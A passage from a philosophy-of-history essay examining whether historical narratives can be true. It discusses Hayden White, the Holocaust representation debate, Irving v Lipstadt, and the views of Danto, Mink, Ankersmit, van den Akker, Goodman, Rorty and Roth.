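Pihlainen also answers the complaint that this view permits any interpretation. An interpretation works only if it resonates with the stories, images and beliefs its readers already have, and this limits what a historian can plausibly do. He rejects the idea that historians could simply discover stories that people had lived. David Carr and others point out that people understand their own lives as stories while living them. Pihlainen agrees, but denies that this makes a historian's narrative any less constructed. The workers of 1990 may have thought they were in a romance, but it doesn't follow that the history of the mill is one.

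His last argument is about responsibility. A smooth, realistic narrative makes its values look like part of the facts, which he thinks is why propagandists like the form. If readers could see how the narrative was constructed, they would ask what the writer was doing and why. He therefore supports White's hope that historians might borrow from modernist fiction and leave readers with some "perplexity in the face of the real".

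Separating construction from falsification is a real advance on White's early formulations, but it implies that interpretations can be false in the ordinary sense. If a fact can contradict an interpretation, the interpretation implies that the fact does not hold. Pihlainen can reasonably reply that only part of an interpretation can be false in this way. But this reply concedes that narratives as wholes make factual claims, and the dispute is then about how much of a narrative is left over once critics have checked those claims.

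The appeal to resonance is less convincing. After 1918 many Germans believed that revolutionaries and Jews at home had betrayed an undefeated army. This false story resonated powerfully with the beliefs and images its audience already had. Resonance explains why people accept a story, but it does little to protect them from bad ones.

### The Holocaust as a test

The hardest test of White's view is whether anyone may tell the story of the Holocaust in any way they like. In 1990 the historian Saul Friedländer, who had survived the war as a hidden child in France, held a conference on the question at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the argument centred on White's theory. The papers were published in 1992 as *Probing the Limits of Representation*. Friedländer raised a question of knowledge, about competing narratives of Nazism and the "Final Solution", and a question of ethics,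 about unacceptable modes of emplotment.

The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg made the most serious charge against White in his paper "Just One Witness". The title alludes to an old legal maxim that one witness counts as no witness. Ginzburg began with a 1348 massacre of Jews in a Provençal village, of which a single survivor left a record, to defend the idea that even one witness gives access to something real. He criticized a 1982 essay in which White discussed the French Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson. White condemned the denial, but he also discussed an interpretation of the Holocaust used to justify Israeli policies, and wrote that its truth as an interpretation lay in its effectiveness. Ginzburg replied that if Faurisson's story ever became effective, White would have to call it true as well. He traced White's idea to Giovanni Gentile, the philosopher of Italian Fascism.

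This argument goes too far when applied to denial. Faurisson said that there had been no gas chambers, which is a factual claim, and under White's theory anyone can call it false whatever its effects. But the charge does apply to White's remark about interpretations. If effectiveness is the only truth an interpretation can have, then the Nazis' interpretation of German history was, for some years, among the truest available.

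White answered his critics in a conference paper, *Historical Emplotment and the Problem of Truth* (1992). He allowed that critics can rank competing histories of the Third Reich by how faithful they are to the factual record, how much they cover and how coherent their arguments are. He also accepted that critics would be entirely justified in appealing to the facts to rule out a comic or pastoral history of the Third Reich, but only if the writer had offered the story as a literal account and presented its plot as inherent in the facts. An ironic comedy that mocked cheerful accounts of Nazi Germany would meet neither condition, so nobody could dismiss it simply for being unfaithful to the facts.

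White supported this with two examples. Art Spiegelman's comic book *Maus* draws Germans as cats, Jews as mice and Poles as pigs. Every page is literally false, and a comic book seems too low a genre for mass murder. White thought it one of the most moving accounts of the Holocaust he knew, partly because it includes Spiegelman's difficulty in getting the story out of his father. The other example came from the German historian Andreas Hillgruber, who proposed in 1986 to treat the German army's defence of the eastern front in the winter of 1944–45 as a tragedy. His critics objected that the army's resistance had given the killers more time, and that he could make heroes of the soldiers only by keeping the murder of the Jews in a separate story. White agreed that the choice of plot allowed the omission, since a tragedy has no room for base characters. But he observed that Hillgruber had broken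 none of the ordinary rules of professional history.

The philosopher Berel Lang started from the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion, that only a literal chronicle of the Holocaust would be truthful. He thought that figurative language always adds something to its subject, including the writer's own personality, and that any addition distorts the Holocaust. White replied that if every story needs a plot and every plot is a figure of speech, Lang's objection rules out all narrative histories of the Holocaust as well as novels and poems about it. White instead recommended modernist ways of writing for events that nineteenth-century realism could not handle.

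### Whether White retreated

Many readers thought White had made a concession. According to Dan Stone's lecture on the debate, *How Should We Write the History of the Holocaust?* (2011), they were satisfied to see him agree that facts could rule out a comic account of the Holocaust. The intellectual historian Martin Jay, who also took part in the conference, complained that the concession weakened the most powerful part of White's critique of realism. Jay also thought it was unnecessary, because past events already carry the meanings people gave them at the time, so historians never impose plots on blank material. Stone thinks White did not retreat. On his reading, White had always accepted that evidence could alter a narrative, and still held that the historical record allows far more meanings than it rules out.

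Stone seems right about White's intentions, but the conditions White attached are hard to make sense of. On his theory no plot is inherent in the facts, so presenting either a comic or a tragic plot as inherent is a mistake. Yet White did not suggest that the facts would justify throwing out tragic histories of the Holocaust. If the facts count against comedy in particular, they must have some feature that fits one plot worse than another, which White's earlier theory did not allow for. If they do not count against comedy in particular, he conceded nothing about the Holocaust.

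Defenders have argued that critics mistook White's purpose. Ankersmit, in *Hayden White's Appeal to the Historians*, argues that historians themselves take the truth of their accounts too easily for granted, and that White's work shows more respect for historical reality than theirs. White's later writing on the Holocaust gives this some support. In an Oxford lecture, *Modernist Writing and Modernist Events* (2012), he examined Friedländer's own history of the genocide, *The Years of Extermination*, almost line by line. One part of the book opens with a sentence from the diary of Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar in Dresden: "The sadistic machine simply rolls over us." White pointed out that the quotation let Friedländer judge the Nazi state, and convey how helpless its victims felt, without having to document the judgement or show that it was adequate.

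This is a good observation about technique. But Friedländer insisted elsewhere that the diaries carry weight only because they are authentic, and that "even a hint of fiction cancels it". The quotation is effective because Klemperer really wrote those words in December 1939.

### Irving v Lipstadt

In 2000 the High Court in London heard a libel case about Holocaust denial. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt had written in *Denying the Holocaust* (1993) that David Irving, a British author of popular books on the Second World War, was a dangerous spokesman for denial who bent evidence to suit his politics. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin. Under English law the defendants had to prove that what she had written was substantially true, so they hired historians to check his work.

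Richard Evans, then professor of modern history at Cambridge, spent about two years on this with two research assistants and produced a report of more than 700 pages. His method was to follow Irving's claims back through the footnotes to the documents. Three of his findings give the flavour:

- **Himmler's telephone log:** On 30 November 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, made a note of a call about a "transport of Jews from Berlin" with the words "no liquidation". It concerned a single train. In *Hitler's War*, Irving turned it into an order that Jews in general were not to be killed, and attributed the order to Hitler. In fact the people on the train had already been shot in Riga that morning.
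- **The pogrom of November 1938:** In the early hours of 10 November an order went out from the Nazi leadership forbidding arson against Jewish shops. Irving presented it as an attempt by Hitler to stop the violence altogether.
- **The bombing of Dresden:** Irving had published death tolls of 100,000 and more. One of the documents he used gave 202,040, and it was a forgery in which somebody had added a nought to a police figure of 20,204.

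Mr Justice Gray gave judgment for Lipstadt and Penguin on 11 April 2000. He found that Irving was an active Holocaust denier and an antisemite, and that he had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence". Part of his reasoning was that honest mistakes would have favoured different conclusions, but Irving's errors nearly all tended to exonerate Hitler. Gray stressed that his task was to assess how an objective, fair-minded historian would have treated the evidence Irving had, not to decide what had happened under the Nazis.

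The case is strong evidence that people can test historical claims against documents even when their stories about the past differ sharply. It also casts doubt on some of White's advice. The American Scholar's *Putting the Story Back in History* quotes him as saying that the best counter to a narrative that misuses memory is another narrative "with greater artistic integrity and poetic force of meaning", not one with more facts. Evans countered Irving with a report containing hundreds of pages of facts.

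But the trial did not refute White's theory of plots. A mistranslated order and a forged death toll are errors in single statements, which White had always accepted could be false. Some of Irving's faults were omissions, which are a harder problem for White, but even there the court could name the document Irving had left out and the claim it contradicted. The court did not have to decide whether a history with accurate statements and honest footnotes could still be false because of its plot. If every sentence Hillgruber wrote about the eastern front was accurate, Evans's method would have found nothing in them to correct. Noël Carroll and Chris Lorenz have argued against White that a narrative's selections and connections can be wrong as well as its sentences, but Irving's errors were too crude to test this idea.

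Evans believed that the facts help determine the plot as well. In *In Defence of History* (1997) he wrote that Auschwitz "was indeed inherently a tragedy" and could not be a comedy or a farce, and he concluded that other past events must have some such character too. If a tragedy is a terrible loss of life, he is plainly right. In White's sense, though, a tragedy is a story in which those who survive the hero's fall gain an insight into the laws of human existence, and it is far from obvious that the murder of Europe's Jews fits that description. A historian could reasonably refuse to write it as that kind of tragedy, for reasons that have to do with what happened there.

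## Histories as wholes that are neither true nor false

White's argument depended on plots that historians borrow from literature, so historians who don't want to write tragedies or comedies may think it has little to do with their work. Several philosophers have defended the whole-story claim without relying on literary plots. Their argument starts from the obvious fact that historians know what happened next, and ends with the view that the central message of a history is neither true nor false. Arthur Danto took the first step in 1965, and Louis Mink and Frank Ankersmit went further. Van den Akker's book of November 2025 is the most explicit recent version.

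### The Ideal Chronicler

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about everything the moment it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds, and immediately writes it all down without mistakes. He argued that historians could not simply copy her record, because it would lack a whole class of true sentences about the past that they depend on.

The missing ones are narrative sentences. Danto's standard example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which describes the war's outbreak by reference to its end in 1648. Even the best-informed observer in Bohemia could not have known in 1618 that the sentence was true.

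The Chronicler can still write about the future as people at the time saw it. "Jones is planting a rose" describes his action in terms of a future rose, but as van den Akker explains, it is true even if nothing ever comes up. "Jones planted a prize-winning rose" is true only if the rose went on to win a prize. The Chronicler could also record that Frederick, the Elector Palatine, was raising money and seeking allies to gain, and later regain, the crown of Bohemia. But historians care about Frederick's efforts mainly for what they contributed to the war, and he neither intended those consequences nor could have foreseen them. Danto concluded that nobody can give a complete description of any event while the future is open, because later events may give historians new ways to describe it.

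Danto thought that narrative sentences challenged the idea that every statement about the past is definitely true or false. His example was the old rumour that Talleyrand fathered the painter Delacroix. If the rumour is right, it is true today that Talleyrand fathered the man who painted *The Death of Sardanapalus*. Before Delacroix painted the picture, Danto thought, the same sentence was either false or neither true nor false. Van den Akker replies that narrative sentences, whatever their grammatical tense, always take the standpoint of someone who comes after both events, and that from this standpoint they are all definitely true or false.

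David Weberman, reviewing van den Akker's earlier book *The Exemplifying Past* (2018), distinguishes two ways in which historians come to redescribe the past. Sometimes a past event has gained a new property, as Jones's planting did when the rose won its prize. This is what Currie and Swaim mean by a dynamic past. In other cases only the word is new, as when historians start to call a woman of the distant past a feminist, though she was one all along. The historians do not make the description true in either case.

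A realist can accept everything Danto says about narrative sentences. Suppose somebody in 1648 had added to the Chronicler's record every narrative sentence that had become true by then. The record would be much longer, but it would still be a list that a reader could check line by line. It takes a further argument to show that a history is more than a list of true sentences written with hindsight.

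### Mink's three features

The American philosopher Louis Mink (1921–1983) provided that argument. Its fullest version is his 1978 essay "Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument", which João Ohara translated into Portuguese as *Forma narrativa como um instrumento cognitivo* (2024). Mink thought narratives have three features that lists of statements lack.

A narrative is more than the conjunction of its statements, which is the statements joined by "and". Mink thought a conjunction was a good model of a chronicle, whose entries are linked only by "and then", but narratives contain many other links. Only a narrative can present a plan that failed or a policy that events overtook, and the historian claims that these connections are true, not only the individual statements.

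Ankersmit's *Narrative logic* (1981) gives a simple argument for the same conclusion. Suppose we shuffle the sentences of a history, changing pronouns and words such as "then" so that each sentence stays true. If a history were only a conjunction of its sentences, nobody would have any reason to prefer the original. A patient reader might be able to put the sentences back in order, but that reader would be restoring something that the shuffling had removed. Ankersmit also considers the fallback position that a history is a conjunction in a particular order. He answers that a principle for ordering sentences is additional to the sentences, just as the relation "greater than" is additional to the numbers it orders.

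This shows that the arrangement of a history conveys something, but what it conveys may still be true or false. If a historian of the mill puts the dividend directly before a paragraph on worn-out looms, readers will assume that the looms were worn out because the owners took the money. They can then check this against the accounts.

Mink's second feature is that nobody can detach a narrative's conclusion from the narrative. A chemist who needs the melting point of copper can look up the figure without reading about the experiments. Historians do summarise their conclusions, but Mink thought these summaries only point to how the historian has ordered the evidence. He called them ingredient conclusions and said that historians' conclusions are "exhibited rather than demonstrated", a phrase La Greca quotes in *Historical Narrative as Performative Structuration*. This is why historians read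 one another's books in full and not only the last page. Mink told a story about Schubert, who was asked what a sonata meant and replied by playing it again. He added that a history, unlike a sonata, is supposed to be true.

The third feature is that two narratives, unlike two chronicles, do not add up to a larger one. A list of events for 1990–94 and a list for 1995–2000 make a list for 1990–2000. But when somebody joins two narratives, the end of the earlier one is no longer an end, so its beginning and middle change their roles too. Mink's example is Sophocles's Creon, who is shrewd and conventional in *Oedipus Rex* and obstinate in *Antigone*. Nobody blames Sophocles for the inconsistency, because each play creates its own world. Two histories of a real Creon would have to fit together or compete, because both would be about the same man. Mink therefore faced a dilemma. Histories ought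 to add up because they are about one past, but they cannot because they are narratives.

I would distinguish a history's ending from its claims. Suppose one book ends with the mill's closure, which it presents as the ruin of the town, and another follows the town's recovery up to 2010. In a combined history, the closure comes in the middle of the story, and the historian may have to drop the word "ruin". All of the first book's findings about wages, looms and quotas carry over unchanged.

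### How could the whole be true?

Mink's problem about truth follows from the first feature. Evidence can settle disputes about facts, and about single relations between facts, such as whether the pay rise made the mill's cloth more expensive. He thought evidence could not settle which combination of such relations to present, because historians have rules for analysing documents but none for constructing narratives. Scientific hypotheses also come from the imagination, but scientists then test them. The historian claims that the whole narrative represents the past, yet has no accepted way to defend this claim.

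One solution would be to suppose that the past already has the form of a story, so that a narrative is true if it matches. Eighteenth-century philosophers believed something like this, under the name of Universal History. In May 1789 Friedrich Schiller told an enthusiastic audience in Jena that it alone could explain how Europe had arrived at a stable and lasting peace. The French Revolution began within two months. Mink thought that hardly anyone still consciously believes in a single story of humanity, but that the old assumption survives in the common idea that historians find stories and do not make them. He recommended giving it up. (MacIntyre later objected that people live stories before anyone tells them.)

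Mink insisted that this does not change the status of single statements of fact. In his view, only the significance of the past depends on historians, and "it is we who make the past determinate in that respect". He kept the ordinary belief that history is true in a sense in which fiction is not, but admitted that philosophers would have to revise their account of that sense. He never said how they should revise it, or on what grounds anyone should prefer one history to another. Paul Roth later built his irrealism partly on Mink's ideas about events. Ankersmit and van den Akker were less radical, and concluded that the problem has no solution because narratives are not the kind of thing that can be true.

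### Ankersmit's narrative logic

Ankersmit concluded that histories as wholes are neither true nor false after trying to find a sense in which one could be true. If one false statement made a whole history false, hardly any history would survive. He therefore considers whether a history could be true to the degree that its statements are, and imagines two accounts of seventeenth-century theories of natural law. One shows the theories' debt to the Stoics, which is the most important thing about them, but misreports what Hugo Grotius thought about the state of nature. The other gets Grotius right but misses the Stoics. Counting mistakes favours the second account, though any historian would prefer the first. Important statements could be given more weight, but accuracy and importance can conflict, and some further standard would have to decide between them.

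He then applied the main theories of truth to whole narratives. On the view that "is true" adds nothing to a statement, the question disappears. Pragmatists judge beliefs by the success of the actions they guide, which works for theories that engineers use to build bridges. But historians can't experiment on the past, so a successful account can only be one that does better than other accounts, which is a form of coherence. Yet Peter Gay's history of the Enlightenment neither follows logically from Ernst Cassirer's nor conflicts with it the way one statement conflicts with another. And we could test a narrative by its coherence with true narratives only if we already knew that some narratives were true.

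Correspondence was the theory of truth most likely to work for whole histories. We can tell from an unambiguous statement which part of the world to inspect, but Ankersmit thought that we cannot do so from a narrative. Two historians of British colonial expansion in the eighteenth century may write very different books, and neither can point to the expansion itself to show that the other has described it wrongly, because each book is partly a proposal about what the expansion consisted of. We could match the descriptions in a museum catalogue to the paintings by visiting the museum, but historians have no comparable way to match their narratives to the past.

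Ankersmit allowed an exception for courts and moral judgements. A penal code contains something like standard stories of murder or theft, and a narrative that answers all the questions such a story raises can reasonably count as true. The exception seems to me larger than he supposed, because if a legal question can supply a standard, a historical question should too. "Why did the mill close?" requires an account of what led to the closure, and Story A and Story B can both be judged as answers to it. Ankersmit's argument works better for histories in which the historian chooses the question as well as the answer, as his historians of colonial expansion do.

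He proposed using "true" and "false" only for statements, and calling good narratives "objective" and poor ones "subjective". In his theory, each statement in a history does two things. In a history based on Story B, "The owners drew a large dividend in 1991" reports a payment, which an accountant can check. Together with all the other statements, it also helps define what the historian means by saying that the owners ran the mill down. That thesis consists of all the history's statements about the mill, considered as a way of seeing it.

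If this is right, the statements in a history can't refute its thesis, because they define it. Historians must then choose between theses on other grounds, and for Ankersmit the main one is scope. A thesis has wide scope when the whole history lets us see much more than its sentences tell us one by one, however long or short the period it covers. In Sluga's book, as van den Akker reads it, the dull meeting around a card table is an example of the invention of a new international order, and so is almost everything else she describes. The thesis therefore adds a lot to the individual statements and has wide scope. Ankersmit has since become bolder. Martin Jay (2026), in *Origami Philosophy of History*, describes Ankersmit's latest book as a theory of how historical representations create "historical reality" out of a past that no longer exists.

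### Andean travellers at the Spanish court

Van den Akker develops Ankersmit's theory by looking closely at two recent works of history. Apart from Sluga's, he chose José Carlos de la Puente Luna's *Andean Cosmopolitans*, which is about indigenous people from Peru who crossed the Atlantic between the 1530s and the 1690s to seek justice and reward from the Habsburg kings of Spain. He separates claims of these three kinds:

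1. Andean travellers went to the Spanish court to seek justice and reward.
2. The imperial system of justice developed from the later sixteenth century in response to them, and its effects lasted into the twentieth century.
3. Andean travellers helped to construct the early modern Habsburg empire.

The claim about why they travelled is an ordinary statement about what people did. The claim about the effects on the system of justice requires hindsight, but van den Akker counts it as empirical too, and a historian must support it with evidence. The claim that they helped to construct the empire is Puente Luna's thesis, and on van den Akker's theory it is neither true nor false. He even says that such theses "have no basis in fact".

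Van den Akker has several reasons. People can travel, plead a case or conquer a kingdom, but constructing the early modern empire is not an action of this kind. The travellers did not set out to do it, and even Charles V did not intend the empire that resulted. More importantly, readers learn what "helped to construct the empire" means only from the whole book. Puente Luna could produce documents to justify the claim about the travellers' motives, but to justify the thesis he could only refer to the book. Van den Akker concludes that historians see a thesis in the evidence rather than infer it, and that a reader who accepts the thesis accepts a way of understanding the statements in the book.

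Van den Akker's best argument is a comparison of Puente Luna's book with Timothy Brook's *Vermeer's Hat*, whose subtitle places the dawn of the global world in the seventeenth century. Puente Luna puts the beginnings of the modern era in the sixteenth century, and both authors use "globalisation" to mean the movement of people, goods and ideas across oceans. Yet no trained historian would conclude that one of them has the date wrong and go to the archives to find out which. Van den Akker's explanation is that "the dawn of the global world" and "the beginnings of the modern era" are short names for different theses, each of which gets its meaning from its own book.

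Historians can still argue about theses. Van den Akker requires a thesis to be comprehensive and original, to have wide scope, and to be consistent with other histories. To meet this last requirement, a historian has to show how the thesis relates to its rivals and improves on them, though it need not agree with them. Puente Luna does this when he observes that historians of the Atlantic world had left out its indigenous peoples. This requirement also allows van den Akker to resolve Mink's dilemma. Histories accumulate in the sense that historians build up a common stock of knowledge about the Atlantic world, but their theses do not accumulate, because a new thesis replaces an old one.

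Following the philosopher W. B. Gallie, he treats the idea of one historical world as an ideal that guides historians but has no descriptive content. This seems backwards. Historians expect their books to be consistent because they think they are writing about the same events. If Puente Luna and another historian were each free to describe a different Peru, it is hard to see why either should mind if their accounts conflicted.

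### Could the travellers' thesis be false?

Suppose new documents showed that officials in Madrid had filed the travellers' petitions unread, that no law or court had changed because of them, and that the travellers had gone home to the same conditions they had left. Nobody could then maintain that they had helped construct the empire, and it would be natural to call Puente Luna's thesis false.

Van den Akker's distinctions suggest a reply. The documents would show that the claim about the system of justice is false, and he agrees that this claim is empirical. The thesis would fail too, but only because a thesis exists through the statements that support it. He compares a thesis to a command: "Shut the window" is neither true nor false, but giving the order makes no sense if the window is already shut. In the same way, someone might say, we can't see the travellers as builders of the empire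 if they built nothing.

This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes that facts can defeat a thesis, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that theses have no basis in fact. A defender could argue that facts can defeat a thesis but never establish one, because another historian could accept all of Puente Luna's statements and organise them around a different thesis, perhaps about how the crown used petitions to strengthen its hold on Peru. That may well be so. But no number of observations proves many scientific generalisations either, and one may be enough to refute them, yet few people conclude that these generalisations are neither true nor false.

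Having to read a whole history to understand it doesn't show that it is neither true nor false. Someone who has never studied physics won't learn from one sentence what it means for light to be an electromagnetic wave, but it is still true that light is one. Weberman makes a similar point about Mink, who thought that histories differ from the sciences because historians describe the evidence in the terms of the conclusion. Philosophers of science widely accept that scientists also describe their observations partly in the terms of their theories, and this has not stopped scientists from testing theories.

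Weberman's pluralism also accounts for the lack of conflict between Puente Luna and Brook. He thinks there can be many true versions of the past, none of them privileged. "The beginning of globalisation" is vague, as "the beginning of middle age" is, and two people can draw the line in different places without either being wrong. Each book can then be true about the development it describes. This explains, at least as well as the theory that neither thesis has a truth value, why historians do not go to the archives to decide between them.

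In other cases historians do seem to disagree about truth. Sluga discusses Germaine de Staël, whose salon played a part in forming the coalition against Napoleon, and complains that later historians treated salons as the opposite of modern diplomacy, when in 1812 "that's not what happened, at all". Van den Akker argues that she is objecting to how her opponents see the salons, not literally correcting a fact, because they also know that the salons existed. But the salons' effect on diplomacy is also a question of fact. If Staël's gatherings affected negotiations between states, historians who kept them out of the history of diplomacy were mistaken about how diplomacy worked.

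Weberman's hardest example for van den Akker is the thesis that European colonialism was a net benefit to the peoples of Africa. Anyone can find events that illustrate it. Weberman thinks it may well be false and that historians should test it, and he fears that denying that it can be tested gives too much freedom to people who want to tell such stories. In his 2025 book, van den Akker replies to a similar example from Weberman, "Reagan's foreign policy ended the Cold War". He says that he and Mink would both accept that this is falsifiable, and that it is therefore not a narrative thesis.

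This protects the theory but has a serious drawback. If a central message that can be tested is by definition not a narrative thesis, then it is true by definition that narrative theses are neither true nor false, and the interesting question is how many histories have a narrative thesis. The message that wages priced the mill out would not count as one. Puente Luna's would count only in part, since "helped to construct" implies that the travellers had effects.

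Something remains of a history after its testable part is set aside. Two historians of the mill might agree on every cause, including how much the wages and the old looms each contributed, and still disagree about whether to present the closure as a defeat. Further evidence about the mill might lead either of them to change emphasis, but it need not show that one was right. Van den Akker's comparison with a command seems apt for disagreements like this.

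One can also doubt whether the truth value of a thesis is the best thing to argue about. Serge Grigoriev's *The Content of the Narrative* (2026) reviews van den Akker's earlier book, which contained a "pragmatist theory of narrative truth" drawn from the analytic philosophy of language. Grigoriev finds the book's account of narrative sophisticated and lucid. On that account, the content of a narrative is whatever comes into view when we adopt the thesis that the whole composition embodies. But he questions the theory of meaning and truth that van den Akker used to express it. He proposes two alternative formulations that may be simpler, and asks whether a long engagement with the philosophy of language is a necessary, or even promising, way to understand how historians know things.

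Van den Akker says that readers of Puente Luna's book gain a grasp of how many separate journeys belonged to the making of an empire. He could keep this description even if he dropped his claim that the book's thesis has no truth value. A realist could accept the description too, and add that readers have grasped something only if the journeys really did belong to the making of the empire.

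## No facts apart from descriptions: Goodman, Rorty and Roth

Ankersmit and van den Akker deny that the thesis of a history is true or false, but they accept that its individual statements are. For example, they think the owners of the mill either drew a large dividend in 1991 or did not. The constitution claim is harder to accept because it covers individual statements too. Its boldest defenders think the world contains no dividends, closures or pay rises until somebody describes it in those terms.

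Friedrich Nietzsche wrote the best-known statement of the idea that there are no facts apart from descriptions in a notebook of 1886–87. Against the positivists, who believe that there are only facts, he wrote that there are no facts, "only interpretations". He also rejected the conclusion that everything is subjective, because the "subject" is also something we have added. The note is a few lines long, and Nietzsche never published it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) gave a full argument for a similar view in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978).

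### Goodman's many worlds

Goodman used "version" for any description or depiction of things, such as a scientific theory, a chronicle or a painting. He thought many different versions are right and no single world lies beneath them. He called this view irrealism, and Roth later borrowed the name.

Goodman's argument starts from truths that seem to contradict each other. In *Notes on the Well-Made World*, an essay answering his critics, Goodman (1984) gave two statements as an example: the earth stands still, and the earth revolves around the sun. He thought both were true, yet nothing can move while it is at rest.

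The usual way to reconcile "the earth rests" with "the earth moves" is to tie each statement to a system of astronomy, so that the earth rests in the geocentric system and moves in the heliocentric one. Goodman replied that these statements describe only the systems, not the earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates his point with an example. Herodotus reported that the kings of Sparta had two votes, and Thucydides that they had one. "According to Herodotus, the kings of Sparta had two votes" would be true even if they had three votes or none.

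Another way out is to treat "The earth moves" as an unfinished statement, which we complete by adding "relative to the sun". Goodman argued that if the completed statement means "The earth moves if the sun is at rest", then "The sun is at rest" is also unfinished, and so on without end. He concluded that conflicting versions are true in different worlds. These worlds are all actual, not merely possible, and we move from one to another by changing versions, not by travelling through space.

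Goodman denied that the versions describe one underlying reality in different ways. He argued that nothing would be left of such a reality once we had removed everything that comes from one version or another, including planets, motion, space, time and even the idea of a raw material. He therefore thought that talk of worlds was optional. "If there is any world, there are many, and if many, none," he wrote in the *Partisan Review* essay, and he recommended "judicious vacillation" between the two ways of talking, much as physicists switch between waves and particles.

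The example of the earth doesn't support all this. "Anna is taller than Ben" is a complete statement about two people, and "the earth moves relative to the sun" is likewise a complete statement about two bodies. The earth can be at rest relative to Mount Everest and move relative to the sun in the same world. Goodman foresaw that someone might try to state the neutral facts as changes in the distances between bodies, and replied that distance also depends on the observer's frame of reference. He was right about distance, but relativity theory replaces it with the spacetime interval, which is the same for every observer. The theory of intervals is one more version, as Goodman could say, but physicists can use it to work out what every observer will measure. The versions therefore no longer conflict, and their conflict was the reason for believing in more than one world.

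### Did we make the stars?

Goodman also argued that versions make the things they describe. He began with constellations. The sky contains countless possible groupings of stars, and a group becomes a constellation only when somebody picks it out. He thought we make stars in the same way, "by drawing certain boundaries rather than others". He didn't think that describing a steak was enough to make one. He wrote in *Partisan Review* that only a true version makes anything, and that producing a true version can be hard work.

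Goodman then had to explain what makes a version true if there is no independent world for it to match. He began with his own puzzle about emeralds. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Goodman thought we expect the next one to be green only because we have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue" in them. He concluded that habit is part of truth. In *Partisan Review*, he suggested that a statement is true if it becomes acceptable by such standards and always remains so.

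Künne (1993), in *Truth, rightness, and permanent acceptability*, argues that permanent acceptability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It is not sufficient because the 1991 memo would still be a forgery even if the town never stopped believing it was genuine.

Hilary Putnam agreed with Goodman that there are many right versions, but not that we made the stars. His lecture *Irrealism and Deconstruction* distinguishes the name "Big Dipper" from the word "star". Learning what "Big Dipper" means includes learning which stars belong to it, so people did settle its membership by convention. Nobody could learn what "star" means by memorising a list. Someone who thinks Sirius is a giant light bulb is wrong about Sirius, but still understands the word "star". Our ancestors created the concept of a star, including its rather arbitrary boundaries, and it turned out to apply to Sirius.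 Similarly, "bachelor" is a highly conventional concept, but English speakers didn't make any particular man a bachelor.

I think this is a good answer, and it also applies to the mill. People invented the concept of closing a business, and they could have defined it differently, for instance by counting a mill as closed once it stops taking orders. But given the concept they have, it was the owners who closed the mill.

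### Three objects or seven

Putnam's own argument for many right versions depends on counting. Imagine a world that contains just three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people would say that it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians held that any two or more things also make up a further object, their sum, and they would find seven:

- the individuals *a*, *b* and *c*;
- the pairs *a+b*, *a+c* and *b+c*;
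- the whole, *a+b+c*.

This way of counting gives 2ⁿ − 1 objects for *n* individuals. Each individual is either in a given sum or not, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and we subtract the one that contains no individuals. The mill's chronicle has four events, so counting their sums gives fifteen objects. The sum of all four might be what a historian calls the decline of the mill.

If *a* is red and *b* is black, the two ways of counting also seem to disagree about whether any object is partly red and partly black. This looks like the kind of conflict Goodman needed.

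A realist can reply that the two people use "object" differently. The person who finds seven agrees that exactly three objects have no smaller parts. The person who finds three agrees that there are seven ways of choosing one or more of the three. Once each understands how the other uses the word, neither can tell the other anything new about that world. They don't disagree, just as someone who counts one pack of cards doesn't disagree with someone who counts fifty-two cards.

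Putnam reached a similar conclusion. He thought it "absolutely clear" that both descriptions are of one world, and he accused Goodman of assuming that sentences which look contradictory must be contradictory. He preferred to say that the two people use the word differently rather than that its meaning changes, because he thought the ordinary notion of meaning was not designed for such cases. He still believed that the example refutes the kind of realism on which the world itself divides into objects in a single correct way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept this belief even after he gave up the theory of truth he had built around it.

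Some metaphysicians would insist that sums either exist or don't, so one of the counts is wrong. A realist about the past doesn't have to settle this dispute. The historical theorist Chris Lorenz takes much from Goodman without becoming an irrealist. In *Reply to my critics*, Lorenz (2014) endorses Goodman's remark that "facts are small theories" and thinks that several true descriptions of reality can coexist, but he adds that this pluralism differs from relativism.

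### Rorty on sentences and vocabularies

Richard Rorty avoided talk of making worlds. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he accepted that the world is out there, in the sense that human minds did not cause most of what is in it. But he argued that "only descriptions of the world can be true or false." On his view, truth is not out there, because it belongs to sentences, and sentences are parts of languages that human beings made.

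A realist can accept every step. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how things are, and human beings are responsible for its meaning. If English speakers had used "closed" to mean "burned down", then "The mill closed in 1994" would have been false. That would have made no difference to the mill. Nobody would have spoken truly about the closure if there had been no sentences, but that does not show that there would have been no closure. (Without people there would have been no mill either, but for other reasons.)

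Rorty had a better argument, about whole vocabularies. He allowed that the world can help us decide between "The butler did it" and "The doctor did it" once we speak a language in which people commit crimes. It can't help us choose between languages in the same way. Newton's vocabulary makes prediction easier than Aristotle's does, but Rorty denied that this shows the universe itself to be Newtonian, because the universe has no vocabulary of its own. Similarly, a historian of the mill could write about owners and workers, flows of capital, or cotton and coal. The mill's records show whether the owners bought looms in 1991, but they don't force the historian to use any of these vocabularies.

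This extends the selection claim from facts to concepts, and it is plausible. But choosing different vocabularies does not make contradictory statements both true. If the history of capital flows implied that the mill was still running in 1996, it would be wrong in any vocabulary.

### Roth's many pasts

Even if Goodman and Rorty were right, they would have shown only that there are no facts apart from descriptions. Some descriptions, such as chronicles and telephone directories, are not narratives. The constitution claim is about narratives, so it needs a further argument, which Paul Roth provides for history.

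Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, argues that Danto's Ideal Chronicler could never start work, because events exist only under descriptions and nothing in nature marks where one event stops and the next begins. If she tries to write down every description, she faces the problem Roth illustrates with Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which a husband, a wife and a robber give incompatible accounts of what happened in a forest. Her record contradicts itself if it includes all three accounts and is incomplete if it leaves one out. If she instead sees everything at once, as Boethius thought God does, she sees only a blur, with no separate events to write down. She could adopt fixed rules for what counts as an event, but other rules would have given her other events.

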